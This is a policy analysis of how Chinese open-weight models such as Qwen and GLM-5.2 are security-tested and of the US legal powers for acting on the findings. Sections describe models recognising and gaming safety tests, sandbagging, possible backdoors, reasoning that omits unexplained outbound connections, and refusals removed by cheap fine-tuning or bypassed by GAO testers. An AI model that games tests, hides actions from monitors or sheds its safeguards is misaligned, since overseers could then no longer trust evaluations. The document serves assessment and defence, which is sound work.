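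Another group saw no uploads in 170 runs. That is consistent with any rate up to about 1.8 per cent, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Cohere's finding of fewer than one in 100,000.

An accident is the best explanation at present, but only Alibaba's training records could settle the matter, and outsiders don't have them. Self-hosting keeps data in-house only if the model can't open connections of its own, and even an empty request reveals its origin to the receiving server. In the meantime, a company using the model should block all outgoing traffic except to approved addresses and record every attempted connection.

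### No proven backdoor so far

Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer deliberately put a backdoor in a released model. In August 2026, before Cohere's report, Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World found no documented case in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). The research on Qwen since then hasn't documented one either. BadSeek isn't an example, because an outside programmer made it as a demonstration.

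The lack of a proven case is some evidence against backdoors, since thousands of researchers use these models and finding one would make a researcher well known. But it is much stronger evidence against crude backdoors than against careful ones. A backdoor meant for one ministry, with a trigger that appears only in that ministry's documents, might never activate for anyone else.

### Models that recognise a test

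A model without a planted trigger can also behave differently under test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Such a model might refuse a dangerous request from a tester but accept the same request from a customer.

In 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu by placing them in fictional situations in which someone threatened their goals or planned to shut them down. Anthropic first developed this test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models' awareness of being tested rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models, among which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, noted in its reasoning that the situation was probably fictional.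 Neo Research attributes the rise to the models' greater general ability, which suggests that the next generation will be harder to test.

A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. It may write that a story looks invented and then act exactly as it would otherwise. Some of these stories are also rather far-fetched, so the same model may be less suspicious of a routine office task. On the other hand, a count based on what models write would miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

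Assessors can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work, with ordinary file names, typing errors and unfinished emails. They can also run each task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like normal use, and compare the results. If a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests in the first version and 70 per cent in the second, the lower figure is the better guide to its behaviour with customers. Reading a model's reasoning also helps, but the reasoning may not mention everything the model does. In the 512 runs, Qwen sent the address of the page it was reading to a public page-fetching service 47 times and named the service in its reasoning 42 times, but it never mentioned the Alibaba requests. Assessors should therefore record what a model does as well as what it writes.

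With open weights, testers can also change the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test in its own Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then behaved somewhat worse, so its awareness of being tested had made it look better than it was. CAISI could try the same on a Chinese model that it runs itself. The technique can damage a model's other abilities, so testers also need to suppress unrelated signals of similar strength as a control.

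A model might also hide its ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In a 2025 UK AISI exercise, one team trained some models to sandbag, and another team could not reliably identify them. Further training on even one correct example brought the sandbagging models back to full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which caused false alarms. These false alarms matter less in a security assessment, because an attacker could also train the model further, so the higher score is the relevant one whether or not the model was sandbagging.

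### The House committees' claim

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee write in their November 2026 report that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The report draws on documents and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, talks with AI developers and security executives, classified briefings, and published research, including a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI. It also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't check.

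In their foreword, the committees' chairmen base their argument mainly on Beijing's control over the developers. That control is a good reason to look harder for hidden behaviour, but it does not show whether the models have any. The foreword's most concrete evidence about the models concerns GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits, which ordinary evaluations detected easily.

The public cases support the claim better. A standard coding test would have missed R1's reaction to Tibet, and a test of 10,000 calls would probably have missed Qwen's upload. But both behaviours are probably accidental, and such accidents can happen to any developer. To show that Chinese models have more hidden faults than American ones, the committees or CAISI would have to search both equally hard. The comparison may matter less to a buyer than the search itself, which few companies could afford to do alone.

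## What an assessment cannot control once the weights are public

A company that sells access to a closed model can withdraw it from every customer on the same day. When CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, it could report them to the one company that ran the product. Nobody has this control over an open-weight model. Z.ai could delete GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, but every existing copy would still work, and anyone with a copy could repost it elsewhere.

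### No recall and no patch

Downloaded weights don't update themselves. To fix a weakness, the developer has to train and publish a new version. Each user then has to hear about it, download it, check that existing prompts and tools still work, and switch. A careful company will do this, though it may take months. An attacker has no reason to replace a model that helps with harmful requests with one that refuses them. A corrected version can therefore protect users against hijacking or insecure code, but it does almost nothing to prevent misuse.

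The lack of a patch also affects what assessors should publish. Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a flaw and wait for the repair before they publish the details. With open weights, no repair is complete, because the old copies stay vulnerable. Publishing the exact text of an attack that hijacks GLM-5.2 would endanger every company running the model, but publishing nothing would leave those companies unaware of the risk. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives the success rates of the attacks, which is enough for a warning. Assessors could share the text of the attacks in confidence with hosts and large users, who could then build filters against them.

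### Refusals that anyone can remove

CAISI acknowledges that people who self-host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Its tests of GLM-5.2 measured only what someone could obtain by writing prompts. CAISI therefore calls the results a lower bound, meaning that misuse is at least as easy as the scores indicate and may be much easier.

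The House committees' November report says that altering Zhipu's newest open-weight model cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent, at an estimated cost of $4,400, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Only one person has to pay this, because others can copy the altered model for free. The figures don't show whether the altered model kept all its skill or gave useful answers. To find out, testers would have to repeat the capability tests on it.

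CAISI did not test a copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. It could do so in a closed facility and publish only the scores, which would add an upper estimate to the lower bound. The two would hardly differ for some tasks, such as the ten exploit tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 refused.

Refusal scores are still useful to a company that runs a public chatbot, because its customers can write prompts but can't change the weights. These scores are a poor measure of what a determined attacker can do with a private copy.

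### From GLM-5.2 to a product with another name

Suppose a software company sells an assistant based on GLM-5.2. Several people change the model before it reaches a customer, and less of CAISI's assessment applies after each change:

| Step | What still applies from CAISI's assessment | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai publishes the weights, and CAISI tests the eight-bit version | Everything, for users of the same version and settings | Nothing that CAISI has already tested |
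| A volunteer compresses the model to four bits | Capability scores, probably to within a few points | Refusals, hijacking and long agent tasks |
| The software company trains the model further on its customers' questions | A rough idea of general ability | Every trait the company relies on, including political slant and the security of its code |
| The company adds instructions, tools and filters | No result for the product as a whole | Hijacking, with the product's real tools and permissions |
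| The company sells the assistant under its own name | No more than before, and buyers no longer know which report to read | The finished product, by testers who may not know which faults to look for |

Compressing the model changes its hash, so a buyer can't use the hash to trace the finished assistant back to Z.ai's files. A host can also compress a model or add instructions and filters without changing the name in its catalogue. Filters may make the hosted version safer than the copy CAISI tested, and compression may make it less reliable.

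CAISI's findings about misuse stay valid longer than its findings about the user's own safety. A software company may train its GLM-5.2 assistant to refuse every question about hacking, but an attacker can still download the original model. The capability CAISI measured in July 2026 will remain available to attackers as long as copies of that model exist.

### Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash

In a similar case, Cursor's developer, Anysphere, released Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). According to the House committees, the public learned this only because an independent developer had identified the underlying model. Even programmers who knew Composer 2's origin would have found no CAISI assessment of the underlying model, because CAISI had tested Kimi K2 Thinking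 and Anysphere had used Kimi K2.5.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the servers of American providers. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Another model, which Airbnb has trained further, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Even 10,000 test prompts without a fault can't rule out a fault rate of 0.03 per cent, which at this volume would affect about 24 exchanges and 75 summaries a day.

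According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that its Chinese models run only through approved American providers. This is compatible with the committees' figures, because a few models can handle much of the workload. Using American servers keeps the data out of China, but it is not evidence of how well Airbnb's customised versions resist attack.

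DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or tried models from at least six Chinese developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also had 25 Chinese model families in what it called "non-trivial" use, meaning that each had cost it at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is a poor measure of risk, because a small agent with access to payment records could cost less than $5,000 to run and still do serious damage.

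The committees chose these companies as examples, so the three cases can't show how common such use is. Such use is also hard to track. Airbnb and DoorDash, for example, had neither paid a Chinese developer nor had a commercial agreement with one, so no invoice or contract would reveal the models. The committees also report that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading public repository, but nobody can tell from a download whether the file went into a product.

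### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose attackers can complete 30 of 100 test attacks with tools anyone can get, and a new model completes 36. If those 36 include the original 30, the model adds six. If 18 of the 36 are attacks that nobody could complete before, it adds 18. The total score is the same in both cases, so assessors need to compare results task by task.

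In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department's agency for telecoms and internet policy, published a report on the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technologies such as search engines. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting the publication of weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence of the risks, judge it against agreed criteria for action, and keep the ability to act.

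Marginal risk can hide a large change made in small steps. If five successive models each add six attacks to the original 30, the total doubles to 60, though none of the five looks alarming compared with its predecessor. Assessors can avoid this by also comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available when NTIA wrote its report.

The result also depends on how much help attackers can get from closed models. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of each in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare the four. Still, its results show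 that an open-weight model may give attackers less extra help than a comparison with fully protected American services suggests. However, the closed services suspended some accounts and their owners can strengthen the filters afterwards, while someone who runs an open-weight model privately faces neither obstacle.

For cyberattacks, the evidence of marginal risk is now much stronger than what NTIA had in 2024. GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks when CAISI tested it, probably added substantially to the capabilities attackers could download. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner conclude that, at least in cybersecurity, no one can assume any longer that Chinese models are safely six months behind. The evidence for biology is weaker because CAISI tested only whether models would answer.

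These results weaken NTIA's finding that there was too little evidence, but they don't overturn its preference for monitoring. An American restriction can't remove GLM-5.3 from attackers' computers. Restricting an equally capable American open-weight model would also achieve little, because attackers already have the Chinese one. The case for restriction is strongest for a model clearly more dangerous than anything already public, and then only if the government has power over its developer.

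Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a report on China's AI industry every six months. That would be often enough to monitor slow trends such as adoption and investment, but not individual models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after it released GLM-5.2.

### What an assessment can still change

An assessment can influence a company most before its engineers build a system around the model. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses of Chinese models to other models almost immediately, but that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. At Z.ai's recent pace, a developer could release three new versions in that time.

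The company also needs a good alternative. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. After a bad report on one Chinese model, a company may therefore switch to another Chinese model that nobody has tested as thoroughly. The committees propose a national programme to give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and the federal government as a customer. Uren considers this better than relying on measures to slow Chinese developers. The programme could make future warnings easier to follow, but it doesn't help a company that has to choose a model this month.

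Government buyers can do more because they can put conditions in a contract. They can require the seller to name the exact base model, provide test results for the finished product and ask for approval before changing the model. Without that last condition, a seller could pass the tests with one model and deliver a different one.

Defenders can use the cyber results even if they never run a Chinese model. ExploitBench supplies the patch along with the flaw, so it resembles what happens after a software company releases a patch. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If building an exploit takes eight hours, as it did for GLM-5.3-Flash, and a company installs patches after 30 days, the company is exposed for nearly the whole month. A high ExploitBench score is therefore a good reason to shorten the deadline for installing patches, starting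 with browsers and systems reachable from the internet.

Defenders can't set the new deadline for patching precisely from the published scores, because the scores cover a limited set of programs and installing a patch too quickly can break a hospital's or factory's systems. They can at least decide in advance which patches they would install within a day, and rehearse installing them.

### Testing guidelines for American hosts

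Remler proposes that the Commerce Department set best practices for security testing of cloud-hosted models from untrusted outside developers. CAISI could write the guidelines, but the hosts would have to follow them. Under good guidelines, a host would publish the model's hash and precision, repeat the hijacking and refusal tests on the version it serves, and warn customers before changing that version. One host's tests could then benefit all its customers, including companies too small to test a model themselves.

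Guidelines of this kind are voluntary, and a host that skips the tests can offer lower prices. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who says that companies "driven by bottom line resource decisions" will always ignore security. His claim is too sweeping, since DoorDash told the committees that it accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. But DoorDash was describing itself to investigators, and a small start-up may do much less.

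A host could also pass a few well-known public tests and then advertise the model as safe. To prevent this, the guidelines would need to include private tests and require hosts to publish what they hadn't tested.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests the stronger measure of requiring all AI models, including American ones, to pass safety tests before they enter the market. This would give hosts a reason to cooperate. But neither mandatory tests nor voluntary guidelines would constrain an attacker who downloads the weights and runs them privately, so working with hosts protects customers much better than it prevents misuse.

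### Inventories of the models in use

The House committees recommend an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from, Smalley reports. A bill of materials lists a product's components. For an AI product, it could name the base model, its version, the later changes and the company that made each change. Congress or a federal agency would have to start the work, and NIST is well placed to write the standard. Developers and hosts would have to pass the information on, and companies to keep their own lists up to date.

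The list misses any derivative published without naming the original model, along with everything later built on that derivative. Outsiders sometimes discover the origin, as they did with Composer 2, but nobody can rely on them to do so for thousands of derivatives.

Distillation makes the list difficult to write, even for someone trying to be honest. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama on answers from its own model, R1, so the result combines American starting weights with some Chinese behaviour. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese developers of training their models on answers from American ones. A single entry for "country of origin" would mislead in both cases. The list should record the source of the starting weights separately from the models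 that supplied training answers.

The Trump administration has discussed a public version of the inventory. According to Hindustan Times, the Treasury Department and the White House science office considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage companies from using the models without restricting their use, but in November it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

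Public disclosure would inform customers, but it might not make the companies more secure. A statement that a company uses Qwen doesn't reveal the version, any later training or what the model can access. The threat of bad publicity would also encourage companies to disclose as little as the rule allows. A detailed private inventory would be more useful to a security team if it included small deployments, which DoorDash's $5,000 threshold would leave out.

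### Alerts from CISA

CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, already warns companies about flaws in ordinary software. Remler wants it to issue similar alerts about advanced Chinese models. He also wants it to establish the AI Action Plan's proposed AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where companies and government could exchange warnings. CAISI and private researchers would have to supply findings for CISA's alerts, and companies would have to act on those alerts.

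The joint advisory on distillation shows that CISA can act on Chinese AI, but it addresses the copying of American models rather than the security of Chinese ones. Its three immediate recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, are that American developers of frontier models detect suspicious use, alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, and share intelligence. None of these would help a company that runs a Chinese model find out whether an attacker can hijack it.

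An alert about a model also has to recommend something the user can do when there is no patch to install, such as blocking outgoing connections, removing an agent's access to email or replacing the model. For the Qwen model that tried to contact an Alibaba server, a useful alert would name the affected versions, describe the connection attempts, list the addresses to watch for and explain that researchers consider an accident more likely than a backdoor. If CISA presented every unexplained fault as Chinese sabotage, security teams might soon stop taking its alerts seriously.

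Even an accurate alert doesn't help companies that don't know which model they are running. Before it became public that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, a Cursor customer who read a warning about Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to think it applied to them.

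## The legal tools for acting on a finding

A CAISI report has no legal effect of its own. If CAISI found that a Chinese model gave away its users' passwords in half of all tests, American companies could still legally use it. An official with the power to restrict the model would have to make a separate decision to do so, and each of the available powers has its own conditions. These powers were designed for telecoms equipment, exports and foreign bank accounts, not for files that anyone can download for free.

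### What the ICTS rules cover

The ICTS rules are the closest thing the Commerce Department has to a power to ban a model. They stem from Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, in which President Trump declared a national emergency over information technology from foreign adversaries. The declaration let him use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. He delegated this power to the commerce secretary. The rules are in Part 791 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and an office within BIS applies them.

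The power extends to any "ICTS transaction", which the Commerce Department defines as the acquisition, importation, transfer, installation or use of information and communications technology, or any dealing in it. The technology can be hardware, software or a service, if its main purpose is to process, store, retrieve or communicate data. Importation includes electronic transmission, and "dealing in" includes receiving. The department has confirmed that the rules can cover free services, according to Law360's *Inside New Commerce Tech Restrictions* (2025). Under this wording, downloading or running a model is a transaction.

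The department can continue its review of a transaction only if:

- it involves a person or property under American jurisdiction;
- it involves property in which a foreign country or citizen has some interest, however indirect, such as an interest in a contract to provide the technology;
- it began, was pending or was completed on or after 19 January 2021;
- the technology belongs to one of several listed fields, which include artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure.

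The technology must also have a link to a foreign adversary. In February 2026 the listed adversaries were China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The link exists if someone under an adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. A company headquartered in China meets this condition automatically, so the department doesn't have to prove that the Chinese government gives DeepSeek or Alibaba orders.

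### The risk test and the steps to a decision

The department then has to find an "undue or unacceptable risk". According to the Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), a transaction meets the test if it poses any of these:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of information technology in the United States;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
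- an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

CAISI's results could serve as evidence here. A proven backdoor would fit the sabotage wording well. A high hijacking rate would matter more if a power company used the model to control equipment than if a shop used it to write product descriptions. Political slant would probably fit only the catch-all wording about national security. The rules set no numerical threshold, so no CAISI score would automatically lead to a prohibition.

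The company under review can use the same evidence in its defence. A host selling GLM-5.2 could point to CAISI's finding that the model is probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. The word "undue" also suggests comparing the model with whatever customers would use instead.

A review goes through these stages:

1. Another agency refers a transaction to the department, or the department opens a review on the basis of information it already has. A CAISI report could be that information.
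2. The department checks whether the transaction falls within the rules and assesses the risk.
3. After consulting other agencies, including the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, the secretary issues an initial determination. It proposes to prohibit the transaction or to allow it with safeguards.
4. The companies involved can respond with evidence or offer measures that would reduce the risk.
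5. The secretary issues a final determination, which prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it on conditions.

Companies that violate a final determination face civil or criminal penalties. Under the 2021 interim rules, the department published its prohibitions in the Federal Register, leaving out confidential business information.

The final version took effect in February 2025 and gave the department more freedom. According to Law360, it removed thresholds that had limited parts of the rules to products with more than a million American users or records on more than a million people. The department could therefore review a Chinese model with a few hundred American users. It also no longer has to choose the least restrictive way to address a risk.

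### Kaspersky and connected vehicles

For more than three years the department hardly used this power. By September 2023 it had sent subpoenas to Chinese companies but hadn't blocked any transactions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restricting TikTok (Part I)* (2023). Its first prohibition, in June 2024, barred the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and, from the end of September 2024, from sending updates to existing American customers. The department didn't penalise people who kept using the software, but urged them to replace it.

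The Kaspersky order is a good precedent for a Chinese API but a poor one for a downloaded model. Antivirus software needs daily updates to detect new viruses and soon becomes useless without them. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would work as well a year after such an order as the day before.

The connected-vehicle rule covers a class of products instead of one company. The department proposed it in September 2024 and finalized it in January 2025. It bars certain Chinese and Russian software for vehicle communications and automated driving starting with model year 2027, and certain communications hardware starting with model year 2030. The department doesn't have to prove that any particular car is dangerous. Importers and manufacturers have to check their suppliers and declare their own compliance.

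A similar rule for AI could stop power companies from using Chinese models in control systems. The Commerce Department would have to decide how to treat open models. The vehicle rule exempts much open-source software if all its human-readable source code is public, but an open model's weights are public without being human-readable, so an exemption in the same words might not cover them. An AI rule could also be harder to enforce, because car importers are few and easy to find, whereas a model can enter the country through any internet connection.

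### Three cases under the ICTS rules

The easiest case for the department is an American insurance company paying for DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, it supplies the service, and its contract with the insurer gives it an interest in the transaction. Most of the argument for a prohibition would rest on Chinese law and on where the data goes, neither of which CAISI tests. An order to stop selling the service would also have a practical effect, because the insurer would lose access once DeepSeek complied or American companies stopped processing the payments.

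An American cloud provider that sells access to a Chinese model is a harder case. The data stays with the American host, so the department would need to rely on risks in the weights, such as hijacking or a possible backdoor. CAISI's measurements matter most here. The link to China remains, because the rules cover technology that a Chinese company developed as well as technology it supplies. Whether a foreign party has an interest in the property is less certain and may depend on the licence. If Moonshot's terms require a large host to negotiate a separate agreement, Moonshot clearly has an interest. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, as the National Law Review notes, so a host owes it no payment. The department could argue that Z.ai still has an interest as the copyright holder, but lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights produced by a computer.

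The cloud provider is also the party on which conditions would work best. The department could let the provider keep selling the model if it published hashes, repeated the hijacking tests and blocked outgoing connections. Remler's proposed guidelines for hosts include much the same measures, but a host that ignored these conditions would face penalties.

The third case is a student who downloads GLM-5.2 to a computer at home. The definition of a transaction covers the download, and the student is in the United States. But it's hard to see how one student's experiments could create an undue risk to the country. To stop the student, the department would probably have to prohibit downloads as a class and argue that millions of them together create the risk. It could hardly find everyone who ignored the ban, and anyone who already had the file could copy it for a friend. The legal objections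 are also strongest here, because the student receives published material for free and sends nothing to China.

The rules are even less clear about derivative models. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. According to Law360, the department says it can review software that an American develops "in collaboration with" a company under an adversary's control. But someone who further trains a downloaded model may never have spoken to its developer, and that isn't collaboration in the ordinary sense. The department could instead argue that the Chinese company developed part of the finished product, but that argument weakens with each round of training.

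### The exemption for informational materials

Under an exemption often called the Berman Amendment, the president can't use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". The law's examples, as quoted in *Marland v. Trump*, a 2020 case brought by TikTok users, include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", a phrase Congress added in 1994, according to the TikTok ruling published by FindLaw. A separate exemption protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value.

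Courts used these exemptions to stop the first attempt to ban TikTok. In 2020 the Commerce Department prohibited American companies from offering the app in their app stores or hosting it. The department argued that it was restricting only dealings between businesses, but two federal courts rejected this argument because the ban would have cut off the videos and messages of TikTok's users. One court found that the ban probably violated both exemptions, and the other relied only on the exemption for informational materials. The Biden administration withdrew the order in 2021, so no appeals court decided the question.

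An order telling Hugging Face to remove Chinese models would look very similar, since it would also restrict an American platform to keep material from the public. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ICTS rules are probably subject to both exemptions because they draw on the same emergency powers. It suggests this may be why the department was initially reluctant to use the rules.

None of these cases was about model weights, and lawyers can argue either way about whether the exemption covers them. Weights are published files that contain information in numerical form, and people study them. The exemption's list includes CD-ROMs, so Congress meant to cover digital formats. But people mostly use weights to make a computer do something, rather than reading or watching them as they would a newspaper or film. The Kaspersky order shows that the department considers at least some software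 outside the exemption. A court might also protect the publication of a model but not a paid service that runs it.

This objection is weakest for API access. Harvard Law Review describes the matching exemption in Treasury sanctions as covering "preexisting" informational materials, whereas an API produces a new answer for each request. Because the customer pays for that answer, the exemption for unpaid personal communications wouldn't help either. ASIL Insights (2021) notes that the informational materials exemption also doesn't protect exports of some material covered by export controls or the Espionage Act. This gives the government more room to control what leaves the country, but does little to help it restrict a Chinese model coming in.

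### The First Amendment

Congress could pass a law that bypasses IEEPA and its exemptions, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the Commerce Department's ICTS office, called the Berman Amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in Reuters' *Why a broad US TikTok ban is unlikely to take effect soon*. He expected a First Amendment challenge even if the government got around IEEPA. A court had already blocked a 2020 order against the Chinese messaging app WeChat on those grounds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution sees the same obstacle to banning Chinese models that are freely available online, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

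The main reply is that TikTok later lost in court. In 2024 Congress banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the First Amendment required heightened scrutiny of the law, but that the law passed even the strictest test. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying on the government's interest in keeping Americans' data away from China.

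That reasoning applies well to a Chinese API, which also collects data from its users, but poorly to downloaded weights, which normally send nothing back. A ban on downloads would need a different justification, and the choice would affect its chances in court. If the government relied on CAISI's scores for Communist Party talking points, it would be restricting a model because of the opinions in its output, which American courts almost never allow. Evidence of hijacking or insecure code would be safer, because those faults don't involve opinions. The government would still have to explain why a warning, or a ban limited to power companies and hospitals, wouldn't be enough.

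### What the Entity List restricts

The Entity List restricts exports to a company but not the use of its products. Once BIS lists a company, anyone who wants to send it American goods, software or technology covered by export controls needs a licence, which BIS often refuses. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides on additions by majority vote. It needs specific facts that give it reasonable cause to believe the company has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. A CAISI score about a model's weaknesses would rarely establish this, although evidence that the Chinese military uses the model might.

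Listing a company does little to restrict its models, as Zhipu's case shows. BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, not in 2024 as Remler's study states, for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. Eighteen months later, CAISI downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, and American companies were free to do the same. The listing doesn't affect models Zhipu has already published, though it may make it harder for the company to buy American chips for its next one.

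Putting a Chinese laboratory on the list restricts the technology that Americans can send to it, not their use of its technology. News reports often get this wrong. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), for instance, claims that Americans would need a licence to access a listed laboratory's technology. An American customer can still break the restriction by accident. An engineer who pastes controlled technical data into a prompt to Z.ai's API is sending that data to a listed company.

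DeepSeek isn't on the list, although the committee approved adding it in 2025. Evidence against a company is evidently not enough for a listing when trade talks are under way. Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) reported in June that the administration was delaying listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. A month later, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration would almost certainly list some Chinese technology companies. But in mid-November, Reuters reported in a story carried by NDTV that officials had stopped short of punishing Chinese AI companies.

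The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law, and updated it on 10 June 2026. The section only requires the Pentagon to publish the names (DLA Piper, 2026), but other laws limit the Pentagon's dealings with the listed companies. This list doesn't stop private companies from using their models either.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese developers can avoid export controls on chips by renting the same chips in another country. BIS issued an interim final rule in November 2026 to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres that let Chinese companies use large amounts of computing power. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Suppliers also need licences for advanced chips going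 to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Data centres and exporters must find out who ultimately owns their customers.

This rule depends on who is using the chips, where, and how many, so the department can apply it without a finding about any model. The Commerce Department said the rule is meant to prevent "remote computing arrangements" from undermining existing controls, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule could slow the training of future Chinese models or make it more expensive. It can't affect a model already on an American computer, and a well-trained small model may need less computing power than the limit.

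For this reason, people who want to act against the developers tend to favour chip controls over a ban. Just Security describes going "on offense" against China's AI developers as the most durable way to reduce the risk. Chip controls avoid the First Amendment problem because they restrict hardware, and they are the only one of these measures that could limit what attackers can download in the future. However, they take a long time to work and depend on customs officers and data centres in several countries.

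### Sanctions for copying American models

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property by distilling American models. Financial sanctions would go further than the Entity List. If the Treasury blocked DeepSeek's property under IEEPA, Americans could no longer pay for its API or sign a contract with it. Downloading its free weights might still be legal under the exemption for informational materials.

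The Treasury would have to show that the company had copied American models, and CAISI doesn't address that in its published assessments. A high score doesn't prove copying, since a developer could reach the same score through its own research. The evidence would have to come from American developers' records of suspicious accounts, such as those behind the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and the FBI.

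A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would make such cases more likely. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models in this way. The government would then have to consider them for the Entity List and for sanctions under IEEPA, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In June, Huizenga also offered the bill as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a draft of a larger bill. If it became law, officials would still decide whether to impose the sanctions.

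### The DeepSeek orders

The government has the most freedom in deciding what its own agencies may buy and use. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created an interagency council to look for risks in the technology the government buys. The council recommends that agencies stop buying a product, remove it, or both. The secretary of homeland security then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems. A company has 30 days to answer the recommendation and can challenge an order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The first order, in September 2025, was against Acronis AG, a Swiss software company.

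The civilian order against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the Department of Homeland Security didn't publish it until 19 October. (CyberScoop gives 26 June as the date of the secretary's letter.) Agencies must immediately stop buying DeepSeek's products, and must remove them along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order doesn't apply to national security systems. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence have issued their own orders for those, with a narrower definition of the products covered, as Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains.

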